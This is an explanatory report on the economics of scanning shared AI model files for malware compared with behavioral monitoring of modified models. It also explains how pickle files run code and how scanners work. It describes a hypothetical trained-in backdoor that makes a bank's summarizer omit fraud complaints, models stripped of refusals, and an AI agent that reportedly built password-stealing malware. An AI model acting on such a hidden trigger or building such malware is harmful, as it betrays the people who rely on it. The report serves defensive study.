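# Why companies pay to scan AI model files but not to monitor dangerous behavior in modified models

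## Shared AI models and the two ways of checking them

Model-file scanning and behavioral monitoring are two ways to check publicly shared AI models. Model-file scanning inspects a model's files for code or structures that could attack the computer that loads them. Behavioral monitoring means repeatedly finding shared models and testing which harmful requests they will carry out. Security firms such as JFrog and Protect AI sell scanning to businesses. Monitoring seems to have no comparable market, at least for models that strangers have modified and put back online, even though both checks concern the same websites and sometimes the same download.

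### What people download

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model gives good answers, and the final weights determine nearly everything the model can do. To run a language model, a program turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can therefore run the model without asking its developer. Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and only let customers send requests. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model.

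The largest public site for sharing such models is the Hugging Face Hub ("the Hub"), which the company Hugging Face runs. It has been the main global platform for open-weight models since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). In late November 2026, the Hub had 3,273,389 public model repositories, which are folders of files, each with its own web page and history of changes. This is the newest count, and it comes from *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), which scanned all of those repositories for malware.

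The number of repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 2,500 a day, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, a Chinese news article from 华尔街见闻 about a Hugging Face report. The same article reports that 85.6% of repositories have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5%, which is still some 44,000 repositories, account for 99.2% of all downloads.

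More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, among more than 18 million users in all, according to the chipmaker NVIDIA's September 2026 announcement that it had agreed to buy the platform for about $12.9 billion.

A repository usually holds the weights in one or more large files, a small configuration file that describes the model's structure, and sometimes some Python code. To save the weights, a developer serializes them, which means turning a program's data into something that a computer can store, share and load again. Some serialization formats can run code when a file is loaded, especially pickle, a Python format long common for models. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the uploader should also include a model card, a text file that describes the model, its intended uses and limitations, and how it was trained. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale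 and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 1.86 million models on the Hub and found a card for about two thirds of them.

### How one model becomes many

Few people could afford to train a large model from nothing. Changing somebody else's is far cheaper, and the result is a derivative: a model that someone makes by altering the weights of an existing one. Hugging Face sorts derivatives into four kinds:

- A finetune is the product of further training on new examples, which shifts the original weights.
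- An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works on top of the original model.
- A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one.
- A quantized model keeps the same weights at lower precision, so that they take up less memory. A model with 28 billion weights needs about 56 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 14 at 4 bits, which is the difference between a server and a good laptop.

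People upload derivatives to the Hub, where others modify them again. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives over five generations from a language model in IBM's Granite series. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five of them finetunes and the rest quantized copies, and nearly all the later derivatives came from two of those finetunes. Other families are much larger. In a summer 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, with 180 to 210 new ones arriving each day. By the end of November the count had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey.

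Derivatives make up a substantial part of the models people download. A copy of Hugging Face's *Models* page from late October 2026 lists the thirty models then trending. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is near the top with 117,000 downloads, while a compressed version of it from an Austrian research lab has 1.38 million. Two more versions on the page have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, meaning that somebody has changed the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Download counts are a rough guide, since automatic software fetches some models repeatedly without anyone using them. But Longpre and colleagues filtered out much of that noise and still found that organizations that compress, finetune and repackage other people's models had become a new layer between the original developers and the users.

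The Hub's record of a derivative's parentage comes largely from the uploader, who names the parent model in the card. Hugging Face's software can then infer which of the four kinds of derivative it is, or the uploader can set the label by hand. None of the four labels shows that someone has removed a model's refusals. Laufer and colleagues found that documentation tends to get thinner from parent to child, so the written description doesn't make up for the missing label. Someone who wants to know what a derivative will do therefore has to run it or rely on somebody who has already run it.

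### One download at a bank

Suppose a bank employee wants to summarize customers' letters without sending them to an outside company. She finds a well-known open-weight model, but it is too big for her laptop, so she picks a compressed version from an account she has never heard of. This version has a few thousand downloads and a short model card. She downloads the files and loads them.

The files may contain code that runs as they load, copies the passwords on her laptop and sends them to an attacker. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog found a similar upload in November 2026. It was named "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", and its files held a program for stealing passwords and keys instead of model weights. An AI agent had built the program, which first stole the agent's own secrets. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories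 in the campaign the same day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim. Had the bank's employee loaded those files, the stolen passwords might have opened customer records or a payment system, and the bank would have had to deal with the consequences.

Now suppose the files are clean, but someone along the chain of derivatives has trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The employee may never notice, because the original model would have summarized letters too. But when a fraudster downloads the same derivative and asks for messages that pose as a grandchild in trouble, it writes them in six languages and a hundred variants, and the people who lose their savings have probably never heard of Hugging Face.

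In this case, nothing has gone wrong on the bank's laptop, and refusing a model that is useful for fraud would protect nobody, because the fraudster has another copy. Refusing a malicious file, by contrast, protects the bank from that file completely.

The two dangers can also occur together. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) noted that Düzgün's scan found five models that carried malware or instructions for fetching it. The five had 2,428 downloads in total, and their uploaders had advertised all of them as "uncensored". The people at risk of infection were those looking for a model without refusals. A perfect scanner would have protected them from the malware, but it would not have flagged an equally permissive model that had no malware.

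### What each check looks at

Model-file scanning checks whether a model's files contain anything harmful. Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time an uploader changes a repository and warns users if a file is unsafe, according to its *Malware Scanning*. It also displays results from outside firms, including JFrog and Protect AI.

A scanner looks for code that will do harm when a computer loads a model file. Finding code isn't enough, since code in these files often has an innocent purpose. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes a scanner that first picks out models that run any code during loading, and a further analysis that judges whether that code is malicious. JFrog also warns that some models Hugging Face marks as dangerous aren't malicious, and that some malicious ones aren't marked. Scanning therefore requires some judgment, but whether the code is harmful is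 a fairly narrow question, and the people who want the answer are easy to identify: whoever is about to load the file, and their employers.

Behavioral monitoring means running the model. A tester asks it for things it should refuse to provide, such as a fraudulent message or instructions for a weapon, and grades the responses. A bad result is an answer that would really help someone do harm. Unlike the presence of a password stealer, this is a matter of degree. A model may agree to a terrible request and then produce nonsense, or refuse a question asked plainly but answer a disguised version. Someone has to choose the requests and decide how useful an answer must be to count as a bad result.

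One round of tests isn't enough, partly because new derivatives appear every day and results for a parent model don't carry over to them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that further training can bring out harmful behavior in models that were fairly safe when released. This can happen even when the training has an innocent purpose, so the maker of a risky derivative may not know that it is risky.

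It's harder to say who wants the results of monitoring. The police might, or an agency that warns the public about fraud, or a developer whose safeguards somebody has removed. Hugging Face might want them to decide which models to take down. Future victims would benefit if somebody acted on the results, but they don't yet know that they will be victims.

Monitoring public derivatives can show what a model can do and which requests it will comply with, but mostly not who is using it or for what. A company that runs a model on its own servers, by contrast, can see what its customers ask for, block those who misuse it and replace the model if it turns out badly. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new one flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight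 model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI cannot recall those copies, and in general nobody can centrally monitor what people do with an open-weight model.

### Testing one's own product

Companies do pay for another kind of behavioral test. If the bank builds a customer chatbot on an open-weight model, it has good reason to try to make the chatbot misbehave before the public does. It may hire a firm to try to get the chatbot to give illegal advice or reveal another customer's balance. These tests share many methods with behavioral monitoring, and the same specialists could probably do both.

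A bank that tests its own chatbot can fix any failures it finds and avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit. Monitoring covers thousands of models that belong to other people, and a bank that learned of a dangerous modified model among them could do little except report it. Companies do pay for product testing, so the funding gap is hard to explain by saying that they don't care how models behave or that nobody knows how to sell a behavioral test.

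Companies pay to scan model files but not to monitor dangerous behavior in modified models. The proposed explanation is that a bad file usually harms the person who would buy the scan, while a dangerous modified model usually harms someone else.

There are exceptions. Thieves who get into a bank through a malicious file may also steal from its customers, and a fraudster with an uncensored model may target the bank's own staff. Academics, nonprofits and public bodies have tested modified models, and somebody paid for their time and computers. Whether monitoring can be called "unfunded" depends on who paid, how much they gave and whether they kept giving.

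## How a model file can carry malicious code and how scanners find it

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

A pickle file holds instructions for a program to carry out, unlike an image file, which holds data to display. When a Python program saves an object in this format, it writes the steps for rebuilding the object, and loading the file runs those steps in order. Python keeps the intermediate results on a stack, a list where items are added and removed only at the top.

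Most of the instructions are routine, such as putting a number on the pile or gathering items into a list. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three kinds that matter for security: those that import a function or another object from the Python libraries on the computer, those that call a function, and those that alter an existing object.

Suppose somebody writes a pickle file with five instructions:

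1. Import Python's "print" function, which displays text, and put it on the pile.
2. Put the word "hello" on the pile.
3. Wrap the word up as the input to a function.
4. Take the function and its input off the pile, call the function, and put the result back.
5. Stop and return whatever is on top.

Loading this file is enough to display "hello" on the screen, even though the file contains no model. Python displays it because it follows the format's instructions. To turn this into an attack, someone only has to choose a different function and input. Python has a standard function that passes commands to the operating system, and such a command can do nearly anything the user can do, including copying saved passwords. The file can also contain a real model that works normally.

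The pickle format allows function calls because some objects are hard to rebuild without them. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library whose weights object, when saved, specifies a function for reading the weights back in, so loading the model means calling that function. Security researchers have warned about untrusted pickle files since at least 2011, but the format was convenient, and PyTorch, the main library for building AI models, adopted it.

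### Safer formats and the risks that remain

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists the blocks of weights and their locations, and the rest is numbers. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so nobody can write the "hello" file in it.

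But safetensors cannot store a model's architecture (the way its parts fit together) or the state of a half-finished training run, as Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) point out in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*. The missing architecture hardly matters if it is a common one, because the user's software already contains the necessary code, but the developer of a new architecture often puts Python files in the repository next to the weights.

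Those files bring back much of the danger. If the user switches on an option called "trust_remote_code", the loading software downloads the Python files and runs them with the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms. Most such code has a legitimate purpose. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known open-weight model, came with a Python file describing its configuration, for example. But an attacker can copy a good model, add a few malicious lines to its code and upload it as an improved version, and storing the weights in safetensors does not prevent this.

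Other formats are harder to classify. Keras, another library for building models, lets developers include a "Lambda layer", which can contain any Python function. Models for TensorFlow, Google's library, can include operations that read and write files. Researchers disagree about ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) called it secure as far as anyone then knew. Casey and colleagues called it unsafe, although their attack worked only if the victim also ran instructions hidden in the file's descriptive data. Many people use another format, GGUF, to run compressed language models on their own computers. Zhao and colleagues also considered GGUF secure, but a year later JFrog (2025) warned that some GGUF models could run code when a user queried them.

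Pickle is becoming less common among popular models, but many still use it. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues found that 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 relied on pickle. The two samples differ too much to give an exact rate of decline. The newer pickle files included models from NVIDIA and IBM, and one from OpenAI with 7.2 million downloads a month.

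### What a scanner does with a file

Zhao and colleagues' scanner, MalHug, first unpacks the model file, because a PyTorch model is usually a ZIP archive with a pickle file inside. It then translates the pickle's bytes into readable instructions without running them, and lists the functions the file would import and call.

The scanner then compares those functions with a list. A denylist contains functions that have no obvious place in a model file, such as the one that runs operating-system commands. An allowlist contains functions that seem harmless, and the scanner flags everything else. ModelScan, a free scanner from Protect AI, uses a denylist. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses on the Hub, uses both.

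The security company Trail of Bits says in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* that a denylist can never be complete, because writing one would require knowing every dangerous function in virtually every Python library. It therefore gave its own scanner, Fickling, an allowlist based on 3,000 pickle files from popular repositories. In the company's test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones.

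Qin and colleagues, by contrast, found that Fickling flagged 99.6% of the harmless models it managed to scan. The settings probably explain much of the difference. Qin and colleagues describe a default allowlist containing only a few of Python's built-in functions. Trail of Bits tested an allowlist made for AI models, on files much like those it had used to write the list. An allowlist works well when models resemble the ones it was written for, but people keep uploading new kinds to the Hub.

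Both kinds of list have trouble with functions that are only sometimes dangerous, because a scanner that only compares names must flag every use of a function or none. The standard example is "getattr", a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to fetch the function that runs system commands, but YOLO, a popular family of models that find objects in pictures, uses it to fetch the part of the model that processes an image. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of "getattr" in model files and could not identify any malicious ones.

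To tell these cases apart, a scanner has to look at how the file uses the function. JFrog says its scanner extracts the embedded code, turns it back into nearly readable source code, and examines what the code does with each function. In the YOLO case, it finds that "getattr" is fetching an ordinary part of the model and dismisses the alert. MalHug traces how data moves through the code. Reading the computer's settings and contacting a server are both normal on their own, but code that sends those settings to an unknown server is probably malicious.

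A scanner can also load the model on an isolated computer and watch what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a system that records the requests a model makes to the operating system while it loads and while it processes a made-up input. ModelShield compares these requests with 195 attack patterns. One pattern is opening a file of login credentials, reading it, connecting to an outside address and sending data over that connection. The median scan takes 12.3 seconds.

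In a test with 252 harmless and 84 supposedly malicious models, ModelShield raised no false alarms but caught only 47 of the 84. Some of the others needed software that the test computer didn't have, or were written for Windows. Another 23 ran but did nothing harmful while ModelShield was monitoring them. Ali and Case recommend combining this kind of monitoring with scanners that read the file, since monitoring can't reveal code that never runs.

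Qin and colleagues instead built a scanner, DITTO, that picks out suspicious instructions, along with whatever led up to them, and asks a language model whether they look like a normal part of rebuilding a model. DITTO caught all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. The malicious set included attacks that Qin and colleagues had designed, so a new attack from somebody else would be a harder test.

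Finally, the scanner issues a label. Hugging Face's pickle labels include "safe", "caution" and "unsafe". A "safe" label doesn't guarantee that a file is harmless, because attackers can evade scanners.

### Restricting what loading may do

Kellas and colleagues' system, PickleBall, protects the user by limiting the functions a model file can use, without classifying the file as malicious or safe. The theory is that a model needs only certain functions to load and an attack will need others.

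PickleBall finds out which functions a model needs by analyzing the source code of the model's library. It starts with the definition of the model's main object and looks up what that object contains, then what those parts contain, and so on. This produces a list of things the file may import and a shorter list of functions it may call. PickleBall then replaces Python's normal pickle loader and enforces both lists. If the file tries to import anything else, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and stops the program only if something tries to use it. Many harmless models contain leftovers from training that are never used again, and the dummies let these models load.

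PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models in the researchers' test and correctly loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, or 79.8%. PyTorch's own restricted loader, the default since late 2024, uses one fixed allowlist for every library. It also blocked all the malicious models but loaded only 157 of the harmless ones. PickleBall had the most trouble with YOLO models, many of which use inconsistent names for the same function.

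Users can ignore a false alarm from a scanner, but if a restricted loader wrongly blocks a model, the model won't run. Kellas and colleagues describe a text-analysis library, flair, that switches off PyTorch's restricted loader because flair's models won't load otherwise, which leaves its users relying on scanners.

### How many models are malicious

Published counts of dangerous models range from a handful to tens of thousands, mainly because some cover unsafe models and others cover only malicious ones. A model is unsafe if it can run code on the user's computer, and malicious if it contains code that somebody put there to do harm.

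Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* uses the broad definition. The company's scanner treats a model's ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the code is for, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. By April 1, 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. This policy is defensible for a cautious company, but a flagged model has not necessarily been attacked.

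Flagged models are in wide use. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for 16,977 models from Protect AI's public database as of January 2026, and found references to 3,757 of them. (16,977 is far fewer than 51,700, perhaps because the database entries they used left out merely suspicious cases.) One of the models they found, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and 24 finetuned derivatives. Protect AI had flagged it because its pickle file could run code.

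Studies that look for actual attacks find far fewer. Two from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because the Hub has since grown several times over, but they show how researchers arrive at such counts.

To see how many model files an attacker could tamper with, Casey and colleagues tried to add a harmless instruction to 10,528 files in unsafe formats. The instruction, which creates a text file containing the word "HACKED", was successfully added to 10,096 of them. This shows only that tampering is easy. To find actual attacks, they loaded 12,973 models in isolation and recorded what each one did. Their system flagged 86 files, and manual inspection confirmed 14 as malicious. Nine of these connected to an outside computer and gave whoever controlled it a way in. The other five opened a web browser, listed files or displayed "pwnd!", which looks more like people trying out the technique.

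Zhao and colleagues ran MalHug for three months on a copy of the Hub inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug checked 705,991 models and found 91 malicious ones. It also checked 176,386 datasets, because a dataset could include a Python script that ran automatically when somebody loaded the data. Nine of those scripts were malicious, including one that stole passwords from the Chrome browser. Some of the 100 malicious models and scripts were again researchers' demonstrations.

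For the newest counts of this kind, Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models uploaded to the Hub between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, two of which they describe as real-world malware. They kept scanning until August 19, covered 224,164 models, and found another 105 malicious models, again including two cases of real-world malware. Most of the others were presumably tests or demonstrations.

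| Study | Models checked | Malicious | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 | 14 | 108 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 | 91 | 13 |
| Ali and Case, spring 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 39 |
| Ali and Case, to August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 47 |

These rates don't show a trend, because the studies chose their models differently and used different methods. Düzgün's scan of the whole Hub in November 2026 found only five infected models, a far lower rate than any in the table, which suggests a much narrower search or definition. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) gives a higher total, 495 malicious models with working attack code, but its summary doesn't include the number of models checked. Malicious models seem to be rare in all of these counts, at fewer than one in 900.

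Even a rare attack can reach people before anyone notices. One of the models that Ali and Case found was labeled as a version of Qwen whose weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but its weights file was only 10 kilobytes. Loading the file opened a connection that let an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The model had been on the Hub for three days and had been downloaded 108 times, and none of the platform's scanners had flagged it.

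### Why most alerts are false

When malicious models are this rare, even an accurate scanner will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose there are 1,000,000 models and 100 of them are malicious. A scanner catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (These numbers are invented, though the share of malicious models is close to what Zhao and colleagues found.) One percent of 999,900 is 9,999, so the scanner raises 10,094 alerts, of which 95 are real. A security team that investigated every alert would look at more than a hundred harmless models for each malicious one.

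Cutting false alarms would raise the share of real alerts far more than catching the last five malicious models. JFrog says its code analysis eliminates 96% of the false alarms from other scanners on the Hub. If it did so here without losing any real detections, about 400 false alarms would remain alongside the 95 correct alerts. The team would have 495 models to review instead of 10,094, and about 19% of them would be malicious.

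Ali and Case also found many false alarms when they tested real models. They ran four file-reading scanners on 10,000 models from the Hub, and at least one scanner flagged 565 of them. Checking by hand, they confirmed that eight of the 565 (1.4%) were malicious. Each scanner alone would have raised fewer false alarms but might have missed some of the eight. ModelShield, which raised no false alarms in the earlier test, caught five of them.

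The Hub's own "unsafe" labels have also often been false alarms. In 2025 JFrog reviewed all the models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning, and judged more than 96% of them harmless. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it had a reason to find fault. Qin and colleagues, who don't sell one, found 21 files marked "unsafe" among recent popular models, checked each by hand and concluded that all were harmless. Most were YOLO models that used "getattr". Another 2,998 files were marked "caution", and 5,840 were marked "safe".

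In 2025, JFrog found more than 28,000 models with a "suspicious" label, including a legitimate one with 3 million monthly downloads, and worried that users would learn to ignore the label. False alarms also take up staff time at companies that download models, and blocking a useful model can delay a project. The same companies would be harmed by an attack, so they have two reasons to pay for a better scanner.

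### Two kinds of backdoor

Security researchers use the word "backdoor" for two different things. A code backdoor is hidden code in a model file that gives an attacker access to the machine that loads it, as in the fake Qwen model. A trained-in backdoor is hidden behavior stored in the weights that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Suppose the bank's letter-summarizing model has a trained-in backdoor. Someone trained it on thousands of letters with good summaries, plus a few hundred letters that contain a certain reference number, paired with summaries that omit any mention of fraud. The model summarizes ordinary letters well. But when a letter contains the reference number, the model leaves the customer's complaint about a stolen payment out of the summary, and nobody at the bank sees it.

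A model trained to ignore fraud could come as a valid safetensors file. Its weights have changed, but all training changes weights, and no single number in the file means "ignore fraud". A scanner that looks for functions and commands will find nothing because the file contains only data. Kellas and colleagues state that PickleBall does not protect against manipulated weights, and the same limit applies to any tool that only looks for code.

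Scanning companies advertise that they detect some backdoors in models. Protect AI and JFrog look for what they call architectural backdoors, in which an attacker adds operations to the model's structure, such as a branch that checks for a trigger and then replaces the normal answer. Some file formats store the structure as a list of operations, so a scanner can notice a branch that doesn't belong there. This method doesn't work for behavior spread across billions of weights, because there is no such list to read.

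To look for a trained-in backdoor, a tester has to study how the model behaves or what happens inside it as it runs. Researchers have developed methods for both, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger may run thousands of inputs and see nothing wrong. A clean result is therefore much weaker evidence than a finding that a file contains no code.

Trained-in backdoors also complicate the proposed explanation for who pays. The bank itself would suffer from the faulty summaries, so it should be willing to pay for a reliable test. If few companies buy one, the difficulty of testing may explain that better than indifference to harm. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for uncensored models, because they need no trigger and anyone can detect them by asking for something harmful.

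## How model-file scanning earns money

Anyone who browses the Hub can see for free whether scanners have flagged a model. Some of the scanners come from firms that make their money by selling companies software that blocks bad files, enforces each company's rules about models and records what its employees download. Protect AI and JFrog were already selling such software when they began scanning the Hub for free.

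### The free scans on the Hub

The Hub shows the results of several scanners side by side. Hugging Face runs its own malware scan and PickleScan, which it built with Microsoft, according to JFrog. The Hub added Protect AI's scanner in October 2024 and JFrog's in March 2025. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs, announced that the Hub would show its results too, with a link to a public report. The networking company Cisco has updated its free antivirus program, ClamAV, to recognize malicious pickle and PyTorch files, and says that ClamAV detects them on the Hub.

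In July 2026, a year after Protect AI was sold, Hugging Face still listed Protect AI's scanner alongside JFrog's in the Hub's documentation. In *Third-party scanner*, Hugging Face invites other security firms to supply results, so more scanners may be added.

All of this only produces labels that warn people. When a scan finds something, Hugging Face advises the repository's owner to remove the file. Ian Swanson, then Protect AI's chief executive, complained in Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* that model-sharing sites typically left flagged models up for anyone to download. Hugging Face does take some down, including the 13 repositories in the November 2026 campaign that JFrog found. But a company that wants to make sure its employees never load a flagged file has to arrange that itself.

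### What each side of the partnerships gets

Under the October 2024 partnership, Protect AI scans every public model on the Hub with Guardian, its commercial scanner. According to its announcement of the deal, it also publishes the findings in a free database called Insights DB. Hugging Face provides space on its website, which it redesigned to fit outside scanners.

In one month of spring 2025, Protect AI answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face for scan results, with a response time of about 8 milliseconds. Nobody can scan a multi-gigabyte model that fast, so Protect AI presumably answered most of them by looking up stored results. It has to scan each version of a model only once, and can then show the result to everyone who visits the model's page at very little extra cost.

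In return, Protect AI can show its name and findings to the Hub's users, who already numbered more than 5 million at the time. Users who want the details of a warning go to Insights DB, and the partnership announcement ends with an invitation to request a demonstration of Guardian.

Protect AI also learns about new attacks through huntr, a website it owns that rewards outside researchers for finding security flaws in AI software. When the partnership began, huntr started a program for flaws in model files, and the program received more than 200 reports within about six months. Protect AI used the reports to improve Guardian, which benefited both its paying customers and the Hub's users.

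The deal gives Hugging Face expert scanning that it would otherwise have to develop or buy. The site depends on people downloading strangers' files, so a reputation for malware would hurt it. In the two companies' joint press release, Hugging Face co-founder Julien Chaumond called Protect AI "an obvious choice." The companies also presented the scans as a way to help organizations adopt models quickly without giving up security.

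The March 2025 partnership with JFrog works much the same way. JFrog scans the models and the Hub displays the results, marking safer models with a "JFrog Certified" checkmark. In its announcement, JFrog (2025) said it had already found 25 malicious models that no other scanner on the Hub had caught. These findings were useful to Hugging Face and good advertising for JFrog.

JFrog, too, uses what it learns from public models to protect its customers. According to its documentation, its commercial scanner, Xray, checks the Hub every few hours and adds any malicious models to a database that paying customers rely on. JFrog probably didn't need a partnership for this, because anyone can download and scan public models. It had reported malicious ones in early 2024, a year before its deal, and Protect AI had scanned more than 400,000 models before its own deal. The partnerships probably benefited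 the vendors mainly by making them more visible.

None of the parties mentions payment in its announcements. Hugging Face may pay for the scans, the vendors may pay for the exposure, or no money may change hands. The last seems most likely, since each side gets something valuable from the other, but the companies haven't disclosed enough to confirm this.

### What Guardian's customers pay for

Protect AI launched Guardian in January 2024, nine months before it began scanning the Hub for free. It built Guardian on ModelScan, its free scanner, and added a gateway, a checkpoint between a company's employees and the sites they download from.

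Suppose the bank from the earlier example buys Guardian. When the employee requests her compressed model, Guardian checks it against the bank's policy before any file reaches her laptop. According to Protect AI's *Stay Secure Without Disrupting AI Innovation*, a policy can cover where a model comes from, whether it contains malicious code, whether its file format is safe and what its license permits. If the model fails, Guardian stops the download and lists the problems. Her model might fail simply because the bank doesn't accept files from unknown accounts.

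The bank could instead install ModelScan for free and tell employees to use it. By Protect AI's own comparison, Guardian detects serialization attacks in 17 model formats and the company's free tools do so in nine, but the difference may not matter much to a bank that uses only the common formats. The gateway probably matters more, because it also covers employees who forget to run a scanner or ignore its warnings. Protect AI reserves automatic blocking for paying customers.

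Guardian's customers can also scan models they built themselves, while the free service covers only public repositories. Guardian's dashboards show which open models a company is using, whether they are secure, who made them, and how they are licensed. If a bank discovers a problem with one developer's models, it can look up whether it uses any of them instead of asking every department.

Protect AI used its free scanning to sell Guardian from the start. When it launched Guardian, it announced that it had found 3,354 models on the Hub with malicious code, 1,347 of which Hugging Face's own scans had not marked as unsafe. But SiliconANGLE's *Protect AI rolls out Guardian for management of machine learning model security* (2024) described more than 3,300 models with "the ability to execute rogue code", which is a much broader category. Many of these models were probably harmless, given how rarely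 later studies found real attacks. A customer who read only Protect AI's description would have overestimated the danger.

### What JFrog's customers pay for

JFrog's main product, Artifactory, stores the third-party software components that a company's programmers use. In 2023 JFrog extended its products to AI models. CTech reported at the time that customers could keep local copies of models from the Hub, block malicious ones and check that licenses met company policy. A local copy also protects the customer if the original developer changes or deletes the model.

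JFrog now divides the work among several products. Xray scans models for malicious code, known security flaws and license problems, and Curation blocks forbidden downloads. The AI Catalog brings these functions together in a central list of the models that a customer's employees may use. The list covers models the customer has downloaded or built, as well as those that run on the servers of outside providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Trusted AI Delivery*, JFrog promises to stop unapproved or malicious models "directly at the gate".

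According to JFrog, each decision to allow or block a model is based on the version history that Artifactory keeps. Xray can also search a company's existing files for models that employees brought in without approval, which JFrog calls "shadow AI".

Visitors to the Hub can see JFrog's verdict on a model and read a general explanation of the threat on a public website. AI Catalog subscribers also see the code JFrog extracted from the model, so their security staff can check the verdict. According to JFrog's *Scan Your ML Models*, customers also need an AI Catalog license to scan models already on a computer, using a command that is still in beta.

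JFrog describes an attack that a gateway handles better than a label. A model called "transfo-xl" had passed the Hub's existing scans. Its file contained no obviously harmful code, only an instruction to fetch a second model during loading, and that second model was malicious. JFrog says its scanner would recognize the instruction. Even if it didn't, Curation would block the second model when the first one tried to download it. A safe label on the first model's page would have falsely reassured the user, who would never have seen the second model's page.

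Prices for model-file scanning are hard to find. The AWS Marketplace listing *Protect AI The Platform for AI and ML Security* offers a 12-month contract for Guardian at $1.00 and lists Protect AI's other three products at the same price. These are presumably placeholders for prices that the company negotiates with each customer.

### Who buys the software, and why

The buyers seem to be mostly security departments. Protect AI markets Guardian to application security teams, and JFrog presents the AI Catalog to security teams and the engineers who run software. When the sale of Protect AI closed, Palo Alto Networks (2025) quoted two early customers: the chief information security officer of TELUS Digital, a technology services company, and a technology chief at Leidos, a large American government contractor.

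The money therefore probably comes from the corporate security budget, and in JFrog's case partly from the budget for programming tools, though the vendors don't publish which departments pay. Sellers see the security budget as their main target. Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, said in September 2026 that advances in AI were moving cybersecurity to the top of chief information officers' priorities (Palo Alto Networks, 2026).

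Model scanning is easier to sell to security departments because they already buy similar products. Swanson pitched Guardian by saying that companies scanned models less rigorously than PDF files. A manager who already pays to check email attachments needs little persuading to check model files too. Selling is even easier for JFrog, since about 6,600 organizations already use its products and it can offer them model scanning as an addition.

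Malicious models are rare, but companies may still pay to avoid them because a single break-in can be expensive. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a bank's staff download 500 models a year, one model in 10,000 is malicious, and each malicious download leads to a break-in that costs $4 million. The bank can expect one malicious download every 20 years, for an average loss of $200,000 a year. A scanner that caught nearly all malicious models would be worth almost that much a year to the bank, before subtracting the cost of the staff time needed to run it.

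Real buyers can't do this calculation with much confidence, so vendors offer their own figures. In a survey by HiddenLayer, another seller of AI security software, nearly a third of organizations could not say for certain whether they had suffered an AI-related breach. JFrog commissioned a study from Forrester Consulting that put the return on JFrog's security products at 282%. Neither figure is specific to model files, and both come from companies that earn more when customers worry about security.

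Official advice also helps security managers justify the purchase. JFrog said in its March 2025 announcement that cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain and Canada had jointly advised businesses to scan pretrained models for harmful code. A manager can cite such advice when asking for money, and would struggle to explain after a break-in why the company had ignored it. JFrog also pointed to government regulations on software vendors when it launched its first model products in 2023, and it sells the AI Catalog partly as a tool for complying with changing rules.

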